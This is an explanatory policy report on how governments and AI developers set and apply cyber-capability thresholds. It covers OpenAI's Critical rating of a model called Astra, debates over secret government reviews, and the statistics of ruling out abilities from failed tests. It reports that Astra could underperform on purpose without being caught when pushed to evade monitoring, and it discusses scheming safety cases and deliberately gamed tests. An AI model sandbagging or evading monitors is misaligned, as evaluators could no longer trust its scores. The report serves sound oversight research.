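The European Union has published its main guidance in full, but it doesn't set a threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, lists "cyber offence" among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. It describes the risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the damage they can do. This covers help for both novices and experts, but the code doesn't define "significantly" with a benchmark score or a number of victims.

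Each company that signs the code instead defines its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do. The company must also allow a safety margin and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It sends its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question a threshold that looks too lenient. Two companies can still rate the same model differently without breaking the code.

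At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise, a company whose model had passed its highest threshold would have nothing left to test against. OpenAI now faces this problem, because GPT-6 Astra has reached the top cyber level in the company's framework.

Signing the code is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign must find another way to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act.

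### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model.

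A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits of every severity level in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

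At this level, OpenAI also has to protect the model during development, before any customer can use it.

These definitions are more specific than the reported American framework, but they still require a lot of judgement. A benchmark can measure how many browser flaws a model exploits, but an evaluator has to decide how many different systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened". OpenAI based its decisions about Astra on expert opinion as well as test results.

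### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra unless the work met stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for risky actions during training and evaluation.

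Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company acts as if a model has crossed a threshold until it has good evidence that the model has not. Anthropic did something similar in biology in May 2025, when it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The approach is useful when a model improves faster than evaluators can test it. If OpenAI's caution about Astra had been unnecessary, the company would have lost some time and computing power, but waiting for proof could have had much worse consequences if the model had been dangerous.

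The phrase doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. A strict reader could put every advanced model at the Critical level, because nobody can completely rule out an ability. OpenAI evidently doesn't read it that way, because it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical. It must have accepted some chance that the rating was too low, but its August statement doesn't give a figure. Two careful companies with the same test results could therefore reach different ratings because one tolerated a 5% chance of being wrong and the other only 1%.

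OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in less than four weeks. On 3 September, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step." This wording is looser than the formal definition, which requires exploits of every severity level and specifies critical systems.

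OpenAI released Astra to the public the same day, so it can rate a model Critical and still consider it safe enough to sell. The case for releasing such a model depends on safeguards rather than on limits to what the model can do. OpenAI reported that Astra was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company added monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

OpenAI also reported that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught. The company's alignment tests as a whole showed that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Even so, if OpenAI rates a later model below Critical, outsiders will have more reason to ask how it knows that the low scores are genuine.

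### How other developers word their thresholds

Other companies don't always measure the same thing. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a cyber threshold based on uplift, which a model would reach if it helped attackers cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google DeepMind also uses lower "alert" thresholds, which prompt it to investigate before a model reaches the main one.

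The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold. They listed cyber operations as an area needing further investigation, and mentioned abilities such as finding chains of unknown flaws and running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

| Policy | What would count | What an evaluator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Which bottlenecks matter in real operations |
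| OpenAI, Critical | Unaided exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new complete attacks on hardened targets | What counts as "many", "hardened" and new |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Reducing the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | What the attack would have cost without the model |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | No formal threshold | Whether the model's abilities justify setting one |

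The espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 would count differently depending on how a threshold is worded. At the upper end of the estimates, the labour Claude saved would come close to the tenfold cost reduction in Google DeepMind's threshold, at least if labour made up most of the cost. But the campaign would be poor evidence that Claude had reached OpenAI's Critical level, because people still directed the attacks and relied mostly on ordinary tools.

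A tenfold reduction in attackers' costs is hard to measure because evaluators would need to know what attackers spend now, which criminals don't disclose. OpenAI's Critical level avoids this problem by describing what a model can do alone, but a weaker model that makes ordinary attacks much cheaper could fall below it.

### The case for classified tests

Keeping the test tasks secret has a clear advantage. A realistic exploit task may contain working details that would help an attacker, which is the main reason AISI withholds its own high-risk tasks. An intelligence agency could also test models on flaws it knows about but has not disclosed. These would make good tests because no solution could be in a model's training data, but the agency could not publish them safely.

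Secret tasks are also harder to game. A company that wants to avoid a government review has an incentive to score low, although concern about gaming usually focuses on developers that want a high score, such as those that train models on public benchmarks. If the company knew the tasks, it could train a model to fail them while leaving the same skills available for slightly different work.

Publishing a threshold without the tasks still carries some risk. A foreign government could learn which abilities American officials consider dangerous, and a developer could aim to keep its model just below the threshold. These risks are plausible, but they are smaller than the risk of publishing an exploit.

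A column in Semafor partly defends the secrecy on different grounds. It argues that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start in understanding new models. Early knowledge of what they can do in cyber offence and defence could be strategically valuable, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. The column also argues that critics shouldn't assume officials are hiding an effective safety test, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. But it concedes that a secret process doesn't inspire confidence, and notes that governments don't approve medicines or test cars in secret.

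### The case for published criteria

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* makes the same comparison in more detail. Governments evaluate drugs, vehicles and environmental permits using some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and independent experts can later examine. The comparison works better for the threshold and the review procedure than for the test tasks, because publishing cyber test tasks could help attackers, while publishing a car's crash test doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

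In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. In their letter, they argue that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

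Smaller companies object that keeping the framework secret favors the competitors who have seen it. The White House showed it to selected companies and, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has read the rules can plan its launch around a review, while a rival that hasn't may not know whether its next model qualifies for one. The Center for American Progress adds that, without a public standard, a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, and outsiders could not tell whether the two had been treated equally.

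Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move the work to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership.

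The two sides are partly arguing about different documents. The best arguments for secrecy concern the classified tests, while the coalition is asking for a framework that the White House itself treats as unclassified. Officials could publish the review procedure, the rules for choosing trusted partners and a general description of the threshold without releasing any of the test tasks. AISI already does something similar by publishing scores and describing its ranges while keeping the details private.

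Publishing a threshold lets outsiders assess how it was applied. Because OpenAI's definition of Critical was public, AISI could say in December that its range results supported the company's rating of Astra, and others can argue that OpenAI applied the definition too loosely. Outsiders can't support or dispute an NSA decision in this way if they don't know what standard the agency used.

### A proposal for independent checks

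The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, while government officials still make the final decision. These centres already work with the agencies on classified projects and don't depend on AI developers for money.

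NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Companies and network operators could then see how to qualify, which would address part of the complaint about favouritism.

The research centres could find a broken task or a badly configured model without revealing the test to the public. But outsiders couldn't see the threshold or judge whether it was too high. The check would also take up time in a review that may last no more than 30 days. And because the centres depend on government contracts, they would be more independent of the developers than of the agencies whose work they were checking.

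In September, six developers signed a White House agreement that Trump called "morally binding", though it came with no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have now promised to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the commitments Stan lists specifies a level of cyber capability, so the auditors may have to judge each company against a threshold it chose itself.

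## Why a finding of "below the threshold" is hard to justify

An evaluator who places a model below a threshold has to show that the model can't do something. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete an attack, but failures show only that it didn't do so under the test conditions.

Failures are still evidence, but their strength depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a certain attack, and that a model with this ability would fail the test 30% of the time because of bad luck or a poor set-up. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 7% (0.06 / 0.86). If evaluators improve the test so that a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. However, evaluators rarely know how often a capable model would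 fail.

### The published template for arguing inability

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers write safety cases, structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how an AI developer could write one for cyberattacks. Four of its seven authors worked at the British institute. In the template, the developer makes an inability argument, which is that the model is safe to release because it could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but doesn't claim it would be sound, even for near-term systems.

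The template starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides this claim into smaller ones until tests can support them. It first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

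For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. One example is a technical non-expert looking for flaws in a power company's systems. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

The developer can't let the model attack a real power company, so it chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks whose results should predict performance in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, with pass marks based on how well people at each skill level do without the model. If the model doesn't enable a non-expert to reach the apprentice's mark, the developer concludes that it wouldn't help a non-expert that much in a real attack.

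Goemans and colleagues point out ways in which each step could fail:

| Step | What the developer has to show | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose risk models | The list covers the attacks that matter | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Plan for new kinds of attack | Monitoring and a quick response would limit the harm | Harm may come too quickly, and companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product |
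| Choose proxy tasks | A model that fails them would also fail against real targets | A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model does badly on |
| Set pass marks | The marks match the skills of real attackers | Volunteers may lack an attacker's motives and constraints |
| Run the tests | The model gave its best performance | Attackers may have better software or training data, or the model may underperform on purpose |

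The template's example no longer works for the strongest models, because they solve all of AISI's basic tasks. A developer would have to argue that the model falls below a higher threshold, perhaps that it can't raise an experienced practitioner to the level of an expert. There is less evidence for such a claim, since AISI has few expert tasks.

Starting with the easiest attacks also assumes that people can predict which attacks will be easiest for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* casts some doubt on this. Irregular tested two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, which it had grouped by predicted difficulty. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the top group,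 Elite, so the predictions were partly right. But an evaluator who saw Sol fail most of the easy challenges and skipped the hard ones would have missed the hard ones it could solve.

An inability argument can also be wrong about what an attacker needs. Google DeepMind published a safety case about a different danger, that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model might secretly work against the company. DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two counterexamples, both accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release caused 45 minutes of mistaken orders that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. A cyber evaluator would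 make a similar mistake by assuming that a serious break-in requires an advanced exploit, when a reused password is sometimes enough.

Even if each step looks convincing, small doubts add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a seven-part fragment of the template and calculated that a developer must be 99.3% sure of each part to be 95% sure of the conclusion, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. A developer who was 90% sure of each part would be only about 48% sure of the conclusion.

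This calculation assumes that every part must hold and that the doubts are independent. A developer could strengthen the claim with several kinds of evidence, such as short tasks, a simulated network and a trial with people. The extra evidence would help less if all the tests shared a weakness, such as too small a token budget.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Evaluators often give a model ten attempts at a simulated network. If it fails every time, the highest true success rate, p, that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence comes from

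(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 26%.

A model with a success rate above about 26% would fail all ten attempts less than 5% of the time. Other standard methods put the upper limit for zero successes in ten between about 24% and 31%. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and its range was even wider, from under 1% to about 45%.

The next table shows how the limit falls as the number of failures grows. The last column gives the chance that a model at the limit would succeed at least once in an attacker's 20 independent attempts.

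| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 41 | 7% | 77% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may well be zero.

The usual way of calculating error bars hides this problem. For n attempts, evaluators often use the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate. If the model fails every time, which is the result an evaluator would want to cite in a rule-out finding, p is zero and so is the calculated error, as if the evaluators were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends methods that remain reliable with small samples. It reports that even with 100 questions, the usual method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

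Evaluators can often afford more attempts. AISI estimated that one run of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones cost $46, so 300 runs would cost about $14,000. If all of them failed, the evaluators could put the model's success rate below about 1%, at least on that network with that set-up.

### Why test tasks are not a random sample of real targets

Repeating a test doesn't show how a model would do on other targets. Ten attempts at The Last Ones all target the same network, and a model that gets stuck on the same computer every time might do well on a network without that obstacle. The software flaws in ExploitBench's tasks are all in one browser engine, so a model that lacks some knowledge about that engine may fail on many of them for the same reason.

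NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark from how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so evaluators may be able to tell which of two models is better on the benchmark but not which is better on the wider set. Even the wider set contains only questions like those in the benchmark, and AISI's and CAISI's tasks are not a random sample of the systems at hospitals, banks and small firms that attackers could target.

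Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a model can always break into 2% of company networks and never into the rest. An evaluator who tested it on ten random networks would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, but an attacker who had learned to recognise the vulnerable 2% would succeed almost every time.

Tests on real products are more representative, but evaluators still have to be careful about how far the results apply. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The same model took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run. These findings are consistent because the targets were different and Zero Energy had an accidental weakness. But an official who read only Irregular's sentence could easily have expected the model to fail on Zero Energy.

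### How a model can improve after release

A finding that was correct at the time of the test can become wrong even if the developer changes nothing. Users may put better software around the model, give it a larger token budget or train it further on specialised material. If they have the weights, they can also remove its refusals.

Some of these gains are large, such as the roughly sixfold increase in one model's time horizon when AISI raised the token limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that reasoning models have more room for such gains, because users can often get better results by paying for more computation. Further training is harder for evaluators to anticipate. Goemans and colleagues point out that a foreign government may train a model on a private database of software flaws that evaluators can't reproduce.

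The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend that developers state how long a case remains valid and what would invalidate it. They add that developers are trying to build many of the abilities that could undermine such a case. This is particularly true of cyber, because attackers need the same skills that customers want in a model, such as understanding complicated software and finding its faults.

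The template's emergency plan doesn't work for open-weight models because developers can't recall them. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight about possible attacks.

The developer of a closed model can instead accept that the model is dangerous and argue that safeguards keep the risk under control, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks Google DeepMind's case in this way. It finds that many doubts that "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" matter less when the case relies heavily on safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model mostly lacks this option and has to rely largely on arguing that the model is not capable enough.

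### How large a safety margin should be

One response to this uncertainty is to leave a safety margin by setting the test threshold well below the level officials consider dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a threshold for open-weight models could be halfway to the level of a human expert. It also describes a stricter way to apply a threshold, in which the upper end of the confidence interval must fall below it. If officials would accept a success rate of up to 10%, a model would have to fail 29 attempts in a row to pass. Ten failures in a row would not be enough, because the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

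A developer can also build in a margin by testing for a weaker ability that should appear before the one of concern. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic did this for the automation of AI research and considered it sufficient to show that a model had not reached an earlier, less capable stage.

There is no agreed size for the margin, because it depends on improvements that nobody has seen yet. Suppose officials consider a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours. If users could increase its time horizon sixfold after release, the model would be safely below the line only if its measured horizon were under 80 minutes. If better software could double the horizon again, the limit would fall to 40 minutes, about what AISI measured for one recent model with the smaller budget. Each allowance is reasonable by itself, but a few together could rule out models that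 people already use.

Existing rules don't specify how large a safety margin should be. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the EU's code requires a company's margin to reflect the limitations of its tests and the chance that someone will get round its safeguards. The code lets the company decide the size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer a score of 25% for how it accounts for later improvements, partly because its policy mentions a "safety buffer" without explaining how it was calculated. Car and aircraft engineers have standards that specify how much checking a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for leading AI models.

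### Fixed, relative and precautionary lines

Officials also have to decide what kind of line to draw. A fixed line is a task a model must not be able to do, such as taking over a small company's network without human help. The best argument for a fixed line is that it describes the danger directly and stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model. If officials publish it in advance, developers know what to expect and outsiders can check how it was applied.

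The main difficulty is deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) replaced its safety policy in February, partly because it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

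Officials will miss dangerous models just below a fixed threshold if they set it too high, and restrict harmless ones if they set it too low. A threshold that was sensible at first can also become too strict once attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, because restricting one more model then prevents little harm.

A relative threshold avoids that problem because it is based on how much a model adds to what attackers already have. Its rationale is that restricting a model can prevent only the extra harm it would cause. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI noted that four publicly released closed models had already completed The Last Ones. A fifth might therefore make little difference, but only if attackers could get the same help from the other four, whose public versions have safeguards.

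The main objection to a relative threshold is that it rises with each release. If officials wrongly clear a dangerous open-weight model, it becomes one of the tools attackers already have, so the next model looks less dangerous by comparison and may be wrongly cleared too. A relative threshold can also cause false alarms, because a model may be far better than anything attackers have and still not be good enough to cause serious harm.

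Under a precautionary approach, a model is treated as dangerous unless someone shows that it isn't. OpenAI took this approach in August when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The developer, which knows the model best and profits from its release, has to produce the evidence. The approach also protects the public until tests are good enough to assess a new model.

But a strict presumption would restrict many harmless models unless officials said how much doubt they would accept. Even then, smaller developers might struggle to pay for the necessary tests. Anthropic reports that the same doubt that led it to add safeguards gave it only a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. Officials can also still miss a dangerous model under a precautionary threshold if they accept weak evidence that it isn't capable.

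### Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

How much doubt officials should accept depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger and F the cost of restricting a harmless model. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If missing a danger would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should restrict any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. They would restrict a model that failed a test of its ability to help attackers if the result still left a 7% chance that it was dangerous, but they could release it if it failed a better test that left only a 2% chance. Better testing can therefore help officials avoid restricting harmless models as well as catch dangerous ones.

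The harm from a false alarm depends on the restriction. A two-week delay usually does little harm, and officials can end it early. Keeping a model's weights private permanently does much more. According to UK AISI, users would lose the ability to run the model without sending data to its provider, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that nobody else can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

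Unnecessary restrictions would also hurt defenders. A hospital that can't send details of its network to an outside company might want to use an open-weight model to check its own systems. A model that was good at finding and repairing flaws but couldn't write working exploits would be more useful to the hospital than to most attackers. A cautious evaluator might still restrict it because a high score for finding flaws looks alarming. That would do little to hinder criminals and would leave the hospital with flaws it could have fixed.

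Missing a danger usually does more harm with an open-weight model, since officials can't undo the mistake. The harm may decline as defenders fix the flaws that the model can exploit, but organisations that are slow to install updates would remain exposed. If a missed danger were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the highest acceptable chance of danger would fall from 5% to 1%. If a model then failed the test and the remaining chance of danger was 2%, that would be low enough to release it as a closed model, where the limit is 5%, but not to publish its weights.
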